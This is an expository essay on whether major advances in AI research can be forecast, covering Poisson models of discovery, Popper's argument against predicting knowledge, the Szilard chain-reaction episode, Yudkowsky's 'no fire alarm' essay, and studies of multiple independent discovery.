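# Can major advances in AI research be predicted?

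## What counts as a major advance, and what predicting one could mean

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) advances partly by building the same kinds of system on a larger scale and partly through new methods. Forecasters can track the growth in scale, because companies announce their data centres in advance and analysts count the chips, but new methods have no public schedule. Most forecasts about AI depend partly on whether anyone can predict new methods, and in what sense.

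Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from a stall to an acceleration. Progress could stall because no major algorithmic breakthrough arrives, because investment drops, or because larger training runs bring diminishing returns. In the acceleration scenario, breakthroughs amplify the gains from growing scale. The OECD's historical parallels show a similar contrast. Airliners got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, whereas DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 because people developed new methods. Bengio and colleagues find all four scenarios plausible and see little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

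Growth in scale is easier to predict than new methods, though not certain. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and developers rely on "scaling laws", observed patterns that link a tenfold increase in computation to a fairly predictable gain in performance. These patterns might not hold beyond the range observed so far. Forecasters have no such pattern for new methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes fundamental conceptual breakthroughs as rare, with so little data on them that extrapolating past trends is of little help.

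### The machine-learning terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. The network's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. To train a network, developers run it on examples, express its error as a single number and calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat the process many times. Backpropagation calculates the gradient efficiently. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus, so one backward pass covers every weight.

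Networks differ in how their units connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer separate weights than a fully connected network. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and keeps an internal state that represents what came before. For each element of a sequence, an attention mechanism scores how relevant the other elements are and mixes in their information in proportion to the scores.

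The transformer is the design behind most of today's leading models. *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026) describes its main idea as replacing recurrence and convolution with attention, which directly links all the elements of a sequence, however far apart they are. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) adds that transformers have a practical advantage over recurrent networks because they process a whole sequence in parallel rather than step by step. Reasoning models, which are usually transformers too, generate intermediate steps before their final answer, so each use takes more computation.

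Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics, perform many of these operations at once. Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips for weeks or months.

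### Major advances, and the lists of them

For forecasting, a workable definition of a major advance is a new method that changes how most of the field builds its systems. Backpropagation and the transformer qualify, but a bigger model with the same design as the last one does not, no matter how much better it performs.

Nobody can apply this definition on the day a method appears, because most of the field has yet to react. More elaborate definitions have the same problem. In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) rank each patented invention against others on impact, novelty and disruption (its tendency to make earlier work obsolete), then combine the three rankings into one score. They calibrated the score on patents by members of the US National Inventor Hall of Fame and found that the lowest ranking decides the result, so strength on one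 dimension cannot make up for weakness on another. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the technique for copying DNA, stands out on impact and disruption but is less exceptional on novelty. But the main sign of impact is the number of later patents that cite an invention, and a hall of fame admits people for what they have already achieved, so the score can sort old discoveries but cannot identify next year's.

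A test of novelty is also stricter than a test of changed practice. Nobody disputes that the transformer changed what the field builds, but Gundersen points out in *A History of Large Language Models* that its inventors built it almost entirely out of attention, which they did not invent. Ashouri and colleagues count a new combination of old knowledge as novelty, so the transformer might still score well on their measure, though how well is open to argument.

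Hindsight distorts lists of advances even more by removing methods that looked just as important at the time. Gundersen quotes a January 2011 review in which O'Hara and Draper credited "bag of features" systems, which describe an image as a collection of small local patterns, with new performance standards on popular image benchmarks. Within two years, a convolutional network had beaten the hand-designed systems by a wide margin. A list compiled in early 2011 could reasonably have included bags of features but not convolutional networks, the reverse of today's lists. A forecaster who studies only today's lists will think the successful methods were easier to identify in advance than they were.

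Lists also depend on what their compilers set out to describe. Gundersen calls his history one of many ways to tell the story and deliberately leaves out hardware and data preparation. That is sensible for explaining ideas, but a list that omits hardware can't show whether ideas or hardware set the pace.

### What a forecast could be about

Predicting a major advance could mean predicting what the new method will be, when it will come, how many such methods will come in a given period, or how much they will improve performance. Success at one of these implies very little about success at the others.

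The content of an advance is the hardest thing to predict, because a sufficiently exact forecast of a method would already be the method. Researchers therefore try to predict something less specific. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) treats science as a network of concepts and forecasts which pairs of concepts will become linked, and how often papers will cite the two together, using quantum computing as its example. Such forecasts could help a funder decide where to put money. But even if someone had correctly forecast that "attention" and "translation" would soon appear together in many papers, inventing the transformer would still have required discovering that a translation system can work without recurrence.

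Forecasts have mostly been about dates, but usually not the dates of major advances. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) observes that forecasting efforts typically concentrated on when "human-level AI" would arrive, an awkward target given that AI already far exceeded people at some tasks, and argues for a richer account of progress. Such forecasts are also hard to use as evidence about major advances, because human-level AI is a level of ability that might come through several major advances, one, or scale alone. A forecaster could get its date right and be wrong about every method that led to it.

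A forecaster can predict how many major advances will occur without predicting what they will be. For example, they might expect about two methods as important as the transformer in the next twenty years. This is a modest forecast, but it is useful because a company or government planning for 2040 may care more about whether its assumptions will still hold than about which method overturns them.

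Even a fundamental breakthrough may bring no large gain in performance at first. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 gives two reasons: some innovations help more at large scale, so small experiments can miss them, and engineers must adapt a new method to existing chips and software. Conversely, a slight change can have a large effect on a particular task. For example, language models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

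Forecasters can also estimate the combined effect of all new methods without naming any. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold each year, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by that factor. This uncertainty compounds, so if the range held for four years, the total improvement would be anywhere from 16-fold to about 1,300-fold.

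### Three dates for one advance

Even the question of when an advance happened has more than one correct answer. Someone first describes a method, someone later demonstrates it convincingly enough to change other researchers' minds, and then most of the field adopts it. This process can take anywhere from a few months to decades.

The neural language model, an ancestor of today's chatbots, was slow to catch on. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a neural network that represented each word as a list of numbers and predicted the next word from the few before it. Gundersen sees no real conceptual difference between that model and current frontier language models, since both train on next-word prediction. But in his judgement, papers that built on the idea in 2008 and 2010 did not demonstrate it convincingly. Most practitioners kept using n-grams, which estimate the next word from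 counts of short word sequences. In 2012 Mnih and Teh wrote that neural language models performed better but were still much less common, because training them took weeks even on moderately sized datasets. Gundersen estimates that the 2003 paper took roughly a decade to have its full impact. The gap was longer for convolutional networks, which date from the 1980s but did not produce the result that convinced many researchers until 2012.

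If someone in 2000 had asked a forecaster when the neural language model would arrive, both "in three years" and "in a dozen years or more" would have been right, depending on what counted as its arrival. Forecasting records are hard to score unless it is clear which date each question refers to.

The choice of date also affects what advances seem to depend on. A few people with modest equipment can write down an idea, so the date of first description tends to seem a matter of individual inspiration. The date of adoption seems to depend more on compute and data, because a method spreads more easily when training it takes hours instead of weeks. Anyone who uses description dates for some advances and adoption dates for others can reach more or less the conclusion they want.

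### Random arrival at a constant rate

Counting advances calls for a model of how events scatter over time. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Physicists use it for the clicks of a Geiger counter. If events come at an average rate of r a year, the expected number in t years is m = r × t, and the probability of exactly k events in that time is

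P(k events) = e^(-m) m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. Setting k to zero leaves e^(-m), the probability that nothing happens at all. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula that forecasters need most often:

P(at least one in t years) = 1 - e^(-rt)

Suppose the rate is 0.1 a year, or one major advance a decade on average. This rate is only illustrative, and estimating the real one is a separate and harder job. Over five years, m is 0.5, so the chance of no advance is e^(-0.5), or about 61%. The chance of at least one is therefore 39%, which includes a 30% chance of exactly one and a 9% chance of two or more.

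The same assumptions also give waiting times. By the formulas in NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, the mean wait is 1/r, or ten years at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the median is 0.693/r, or about seven years. The mean is longer because occasional very long waits pull it up. In *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, written for NASA, Adams (2017) uses the same model to calculate that land that floods once a century on average has a 9.5% chance of at least one flood in any ten years. He notes that, in this model, the chance of a future event doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. A decade without a major advance in AI would therefore not make one overdue, and the chance of one in the following five years would still be 39%.

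Both assumptions are doubtful for a research field. The rate may change as the number of researchers and the supply of compute change. This is fairly easy to handle, and NIST suggests dividing the period into stretches that each have a constant rate. With a rate of 0.05 for two years and 0.2 for the next three, m is 0.7 and the chance of at least one advance rises to 50%.

Assuming that advances are independent is a bigger problem, because one advance can make the next easier to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that research breakthroughs will intensify an acceleration that AI systems themselves contribute to. To allow for this dependence, a forecaster would need to know how much each advance helps the next, which is hard to estimate from a short historical record.

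People who have thought about whether major advances can be predicted tend towards one of three views. Some think breakthroughs are insights that nobody can schedule, so nobody can use trends in funding or hardware to predict when they will happen. Others think compute, data and prior knowledge determine the timing, and that once these are in place, somebody will soon make the advance. A third group thinks advances arrive at random, but at a rate that one can estimate from past ones.

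## The view that breakthroughs are unscheduled insights

Every major advance starts as an idea nobody has had yet, and some people think this alone makes its date impossible to forecast. The best-known argument for this view comes from philosophy and applies to all human knowledge, not just AI.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Karl Popper published the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against historicism, the idea that scholars can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. The blogger naimisha_forest quotes the argument's steps in the post *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. He then claims that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concludes that nobody can predict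 the future course of history, that no scientific theory of historical development can support predictions, and that historicism therefore fails.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its claim about scientific knowledge, which he thought convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire, an economics and politics site, explains that this is because anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. Popper applied this to machines as well as people, since a computer that could work out today the result it will reach tomorrow would have reached that result today.

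The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted the argument and illustrated it with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, hub and spokes. The forecaster then realizes that the prediction has failed, because giving that description already counts as inventing the wheel.

In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that the social sciences cannot find in what they study, so their attempts at scientific explanation must fail. In *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), Morrison rejected this position, objecting that it would mean nobody could ever scientifically predict anything social.

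The wheel example shows only that nobody can predict the full content of an invention without inventing it. The Stone Age forecaster could still have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way to move a heavy load with half as many people. That prediction has a date and a measure of success, and the forecaster could make it without knowing what a wheel is. The forecaster might have had too little evidence to make it reliably, but there is nothing contradictory about making it.

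The argument doesn't rule out predicting rates either. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year, and hire examiners to match, without knowing what any of them will contain. MacIntyre later counted statistical regularities among the predictable parts of social life. So Popper's premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is broader than the reason he gives for it.

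Even for predicting a breakthrough's content, the argument applies only until someone first describes the method. After that, forecasters can name the method and ask when it will work well enough to spread. Predicting in 2000 that convolutional networks would one day take over image recognition would not have required inventing them, since other people had already described them.

If major advances are unpredictable in a stronger sense than this, the evidence has to come from history.

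### Rutherford, Szilard and the neutron

The favourite historical case is from September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in a talk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in *The Times* on 12 September, and that afternoon he became the first person to think of a reasonable way to get that power, while at a street corner in London.

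Rutherford's talk was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and an experimenter has to use a lot of energy to get an occasional hit. Neutrons have no charge, so they can drift into a nucleus. Szilard realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more nuclei. The number of reactions would double at each step, with no further energy from the experimenter.

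Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the episode as a warning about AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). An eminent expert ruled something out, and less than a day later someone had worked out how it might be done. Russell thinks human-level AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs, but this doesn't reassure him, because they could come just as suddenly.

The obvious reply is that Szilard's idea depended on the discovery of the neutron, which James Chadwick had announced only a year and a half earlier, in February 1932. The idea could hardly have come two years sooner. MiGFlug's *Moonshine*, a popular history on a commercial blog, claims that it could not have come even one year sooner, but by September 1932 physicists had already known of the neutron for six months. On this reading, the neutron was a prerequisite, and once it had been discovered, any good physicist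 who thought about it could have arrived at the chain reaction. The many cases in which separate people make the same discovery at about the same time support this reading.

I think this reply is only half successful, though.

The discovery of the neutron explains why the idea didn't come in 1925, but not why it came in 1933 rather than 1932 or 1936. Chadwick discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory, and according to the American Nuclear Society, the *Times* article mentioned using neutrons to transmute nuclei. Yet Rutherford, the person best placed to see what the neutron made possible, didn't see it.

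The "less than a day" figure is misleading for a different reason. Szilard had a mechanism in 1933 but no material that would sustain it. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938, and the first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard's walk. The idea came without warning, but a physicist who followed the field after 1938 had almost four years to see a working reactor coming.

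### Yudkowsky's cases

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay about AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that signs that a breakthrough is near are much easier to see afterwards. He says important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who later build them. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

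Yudkowsky argues that people who say an advance is "fifty years" away are expressing the feeling of not knowing how to do it, which is much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. He doesn't take the phrase as a sign that the advance is near, since people also said it when flight really was fifty years away. He adds that when an advance arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, so someone with average knowledge of a field learns little from their own sense of how hard the problem is. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have now, though in machine learning a graduate student can often do in a week what was barely possible five years earlier.

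At a conference where a panel of prominent AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the best systems then scored 50 to 60%. A paper from within about six weeks of the conference reported up to 70%, which didn't refute the forecast but closed much of the gap. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't say what is impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about what is impossible in ten.

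Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do all occupations gave a combined forecast of even odds within 121 years, while those asked about all tasks gave 44 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap to mean that the researchers were giving numbers without a model behind them. A reader of the essay suggested instead that the first group had already dated a series of increasingly difficult occupations and wanted the last date to be later than the rest.

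The historical cases are a selective sample, because people retell a great expert's wrong prediction but rarely collect the occasions when an expert said "not for decades" and was right. The essay also leaves out predictions that were too optimistic, such as the expectation among many physicists in the 1950s that nuclear fusion power stations would arrive within a few decades. Such cases would support the claim that dates are hard to predict, but not the impression that breakthroughs usually come sooner than experts think. Measuring how often experts miss an imminent advance would require looking at all the predictions from a given period, including the dull ones.

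Fermi's case is also weaker evidence than it looks. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!", but put the chance at 10% when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him. About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so one of them happening doesn't show that Fermi's judgement was bad. A 10% chance was also enough to justify preparing for a chain reaction.

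### Who is betting on a new idea

People who hold this view about AI today usually also claim that building larger versions of current systems will not be enough. The two claims are separate, because someone could think that AI needs a new idea and that the date of that idea is fairly predictable.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start the company Safe Superintelligence. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he thinks, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". If he is right, the growth of compute will be a worse guide to progress in the next few years than it was in the last few. But the boundaries aren't sharp, because researchers also developed reasoning models during his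 age of scaling. By mentioning big computers, he also concedes that ideas alone won't be enough.

Yann LeCun had said that "just" scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. In 2025 he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and launched AMI Labs to work on an alternative called world models, which are systems that learn to predict the results of actions. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract description that leaves out unnecessary detail. It then makes predictions at that level instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move unfamiliar objects on command.

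The argument that AI is missing an idea rests largely on how little experience people need to learn. Transformer's writer passed a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, and billions more in simulation, and still makes odd mistakes. This is good evidence that a more efficient way to learn exists, since human brains use one, but much weaker evidence that AI has to find it. With enough data and compute, an inefficient method might match human ability before anyone finds a more efficient one, and Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

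Several other new companies are pursuing world models or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and at least one won't disclose its approach. By leaving leading laboratories, their founders have shown that they take the need for a new idea seriously, but they may still think its date can be predicted. LeCun thinks he already knows roughly what the idea is, so for him the open question is when it will work at scale, and Popper's argument doesn't apply to that. Needing a new paradigm also doesn't mean the wait will be long, as the blogger Scott Alexander has argued.

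### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* pointed to scarce data, a more practical reason for doubt than Popper's. The best evidence it found came from statistical models of past benchmark scores, which suggested that sudden large improvements were unlikely but could not rule them out. The report also warned that overcoming current systems' limitations could take many years if it required a major conceptual breakthrough. More history or better records could partly fix the shortage of data, but they would not resolve Popper's objection.

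In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put more emphasis on how unpredictable capabilities are. They write that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular abilities, or at what point more compute and data will start to bring diminishing returns. They also report disagreement about how unpredictable sudden jumps in ability are, and nobody yet knows whether better forecasting methods would help.

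They don't treat a breakthrough as necessary for rapid progress to continue. In the scenario where it continues to 2030, developers either extend existing methods or invent new ones to overcome weaknesses such as AI systems' inability to keep learning on the job. Their scenario of slower progress resembles the history of antibiotics, where discoveries came quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then became rarer as researchers exhausted what existing methods could find.

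One development between the two editions partly supports both sides. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes gains in mathematics and science during 2025 that came largely without bigger training runs, and infers that developers have more clever techniques to discover. A forecast based only on compute trends would have missed much of this improvement. However, the new techniques did not take decades to arrive.

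### Forecasting without a schedule

This view mainly implies that forecasters should give a wide range of plausible dates. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of the past said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when a development was a day away and when it was decades away. He thinks people can rarely predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead, even if they are close to the leading project. This counts against confident predictions that AGI is either near or far.

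A reader of his essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls. As with a Poisson process, earlier rolls don't help predict when the 1 will appear, so the expected wait is still 20 rolls immediately before it does. There is about a 10% chance of success within two rolls and about a 10% chance of needing more than 45.

But an event can come without warning and still have a known rate. With a 20-sided die, the chance of a 1 in the next ten rolls is 40%. Prediction is harder for someone who doesn't know how many sides the die has. If it is equally likely to have 6, 20 or 100, the chance of a 1 in the next ten rolls barely changes, at about 45%, but the chance of waiting more than 100 rolls rises from 0.6% to about 12%. Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic about predicting AGI, because he thinks nobody knows how many more insights it needs,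 and that people still won't know how many remain after the next breakthrough.

In his view, milestones don't help much, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but more about how well a computer could play chess with narrow techniques.

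This is why Yudkowsky compares AGI to a fire without an alarm. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, 75% of students who were alone in a room filling with smoke responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. An alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to stay arguable, like the smoke, almost until it arrives. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, quotes his conclusion that people must either act despite the uncertainty or wait until it is probably too late to help much.

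## The view that compute, data and prior knowledge set the date

Szilard could not have thought of a neutron chain reaction before physicists knew about neutrons. Some sociologists and AI researchers think most advances depend on earlier developments in this way, which would make their dates more predictable than Popper's argument suggests. They argue that an advance needs prerequisites, which may be ideas, datasets, machines or money, and that once these all exist, many people can make the advance. They therefore expect somebody to make it soon afterwards, so its date would depend on when the last prerequisite arrives rather than on who the inventor is.

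Nearly everyone agrees that advances need prerequisites, but people disagree about what happens once the prerequisites exist, because someone still has to think of combining them. The laser's forerunner, the maser, relied on science and technology that had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of putting them together, according to Joan Bromberg's history of the laser, as cited by the blog (Roughly) Daily. Knowing when the last prerequisite arrived would have been little help in predicting when the maser would appear.

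Even where the argument is right, to predict an advance, a forecaster must know its prerequisites and when the last one will arrive. Both are easy to identify in hindsight, but nobody can list everything an unknown method will need. Compute is a partial exception, because almost every AI method needs it and analysts can measure its growth. This is largely why the argument appeals to AI forecasters.

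### Ogburn, Thomas and Merton

The main historical evidence is that people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases and said the list "could be extended considerably by further research" (quoted in Heleo). They reasoned that any large population has plenty of able people, so periods differ in the stock of earlier inventions people can build on. They suggested, for example, that the steamboat was inevitable once boats and steam engines existed.

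According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had both been developing telephones when Bell beat Gray to the patent office by a few hours on 14 February 1876. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs at about the same time. An article in *The Psychologist* says a sociologist might infer from this that the technology would have emerged anyway if either man had never been born.

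The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and discoveries made only once singletons. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he had collected 261 multiples by 1961 and noticed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, rediscovered for centuries. He thought singletons needed explaining, though most people find it surprising when two scientists make the same discovery. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

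Merton explained singletons by arguing that the first discoverer had forestalled the others. As the historian John Hedley Brooke describes the argument, scientists' concern with priority shows that they expect someone else to get there if they don't. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biographer says a scientist had no interest in priority, the scientist will probably be fighting over it a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon W. S. Halsted indifferent to priority, but about twenty pages later quoted a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years.

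A researcher's worry about rivals shows only that the rivals are working on the same problem, not that they would have solved it. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since independent discoveries by several people count as confirmation, and a discovery by only one person can be explained by saying that others would have made it too if the first hadn't been published.

Merton was more careful about inevitability than some people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) says a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He adds that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people it takes to make success likely within a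 given time. He warns that if funders avoided "wasteful duplication" by paying only one team to work on each problem, a discovery could become anything but inevitable. A discovery therefore requires researchers' attention as well as knowledge and tools, and a field can withdraw that attention.

He still thought individuals mattered. In his account, other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them, each making a few. The absence of one such person could therefore delay a series of advances, even if it prevented none of them.

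### Sutton, Hooker and the price of compute

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a related argument about AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but the largest gains eventually came from search and learning, two general methods that keep improving with more compute. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as though their compute will stay the same, so adding human knowledge seems like one of the few ways to improve their programs. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

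Sutton's argument suggests a way to estimate dates, although he gives none. Hans Moravec had already tried it for human-level machines. Suppose that a method needs a thousand times more calculation per dollar than current chips provide, and that the price of calculation halves every two years. Ten halvings would cut the price by a factor of 1,024, so the method should become affordable in about 20 years. A forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of ten will be wrong by less than seven years.

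This works only for a method that someone has already described, but search and learning are broad families of methods. Sutton also chose fields where a general method had already won. Evolving computer programs through random mutation and selection is also general and can use any amount of compute, but it has never become the main way to build AI.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, gave hardware a larger role in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She describes how Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Programmable computers arrived with the electronics of the 1940s. Similarly, neural networks became practical on a large scale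 only after researchers adapted GPUs to run them.

Hooker's cases are good evidence that hardware can hold an idea back for decades. But they also weaken the case that the winning idea was inevitable, because the customers who paid for GPUs wanted better graphics. If the mass market had wanted chips that were good at following long chains of logical rules, a different approach to AI might have won and might now seem inevitable. Hooker gives capsule networks, an image-recognition design, as an example of an idea that current hardware may be holding back. Their operations run badly on current chips, so researchers can't easily find out how well they would work at scale, and their poor record is weak evidence against them.

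The last prerequisite can therefore come from an industry that AI researchers aren't watching. In 1995, someone using hardware to predict when neural networks would succeed would have had to forecast demand for computer games. Prediction becomes somewhat easier once the chips exist, because methods that suit them have an advantage. Companies now design chips for neural networks, which strengthens that advantage and may delay any major advance that needs a different kind of machine.

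### Price's orchard

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price questioned whether a discovery must have been inevitable because several people made it independently. He imagined an orchard with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for an apple at random. Some apples end up in one person's hand and some in several people's hands at once, while nobody touches the rest.

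The apples are discoveries whose prerequisites exist, and the pickers are scientists. The Poisson formula gives the proportions, where m is now the average number of people who make each discovery. In Price's orchard m is 1, so the chance that nobody finds a particular apple is e^(-1), or 37%. The chance that exactly one person finds it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Of the roughly 632 apples found, about 264, or 42%, are multiples. A historian who saw only the apples that were found might conclude that discovery was almost inevitable, even though the pickers missed more than a third of the apples.

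Merton's data offer a way to check this. A list of multiples contains no singletons, and nobody can list the discoveries that everyone missed, but the mean can still be estimated from the multiples alone. The formula gives e^(-m) m^3 / 6 for triplets, which are discoveries made by three people, and e^(-m) m^2 / 2 for doublets. Dividing one by the other leaves

triplets / doublets = m / 3

Merton's 1961 collection included 179 doublets and 51 triplets. The ratio of triplets to doublets is 0.285, so m is about 0.85, fairly close to Price's assumption of 1.

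| Number of discoverers | Share if m = 1 | Share if m = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 43% |
| One | 37% | 36% |
| Two | 18% | 15% |
| Three | 6% | 4% |
| Four or more | 2% | 1% |

The fit is worse for larger groups. By the same reasoning, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets should be m/4. Merton had 17 quadruplets, which makes m about 1.33, so his collection has more large multiples than a mean of 0.85 would produce. Historians may notice large multiples more often. Some discoveries may also attract far more people than others, so no single mean would describe them all.

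Such differences could make the estimate very misleading. Suppose nine in ten available discoveries interest so few people that their mean is 0.05, while the rest have a mean of 0.85. About 94% of doublets would come from the popular tenth, and the ratio of triplets to doublets would imply a mean of 0.8. Yet people would miss about 90% of all available discoveries. Lists of multiples are mainly evidence about discoveries that many people were looking for.

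### Simonton's case for chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed Price's idea into a general argument that chance explains multiples better than either genius or the spirit of the times. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, a collection of summaries of his papers, he reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the numbers of discoverers in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he tested the three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support for chance, followed by the spirit of the times. He concluded that scientific progress is largely indeterminate, because a high proportion of potential discoveries fail completely. He thought chance also counted against the theory of great geniuses.

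The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that scientists communicate, so one person's success changes what the others do. They proposed a "contagious" Poisson distribution instead, in which one discovery makes further discoveries of the same thing less likely. Simonton replied that their distribution turns into the ordinary Poisson as the effect of communication shrinks to zero. In all three data sets he examined, the effect was small and in the opposite direction from what they had predicted. He also found that both distributions imply that people miss more than a third of potential discoveries.

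Simonton's own simulations greatly weaken that last claim. In 1986 he ran six, which all used the same basic random mechanism but added complications such as communication between scientists, discoveries running out, and some discoveries being easier than others. They produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger multiples, but different numbers of discoveries that everyone missed. We therefore can't tell from data on multiples how many potential discoveries nobody makes, which is the number that matters most for deciding whether advances are inevitable.

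The orchard analogy also leaves out time. Apples that everybody misses stay on the tree, and if the pickers return every year and m is 1 each time, 37% of the apples remain after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three. An advance can therefore depend on chance in any given year and still be very likely within a few years of its last prerequisite. Simonton showed that chance can produce multiples, so multiples alone don't prove that an advance was inevitable. Estimating how long advances take requires measuring how often people make the same discovery per year.

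### How often people really repeat a discovery

Famous examples can't provide this rate, because nobody compiled them from a complete list of discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that come closer to measuring it. Structural biologists deposit protein structures in a shared database, usually before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%.

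Yet 63% of the same academics said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. The two figures are compatible, since a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects gives a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. Scientists' worries about priority are therefore reasonable, but they don't show that rivals were close to making most singleton discoveries.

The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013 the US patent office held formal proceedings when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, and Clancy calculates that these affected about 0.02% of successful applications. Patents may understate the true rate, though, because people have less reason to report a tie. As INSEAD Knowledge explains, several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery but generally not for a technological invention.

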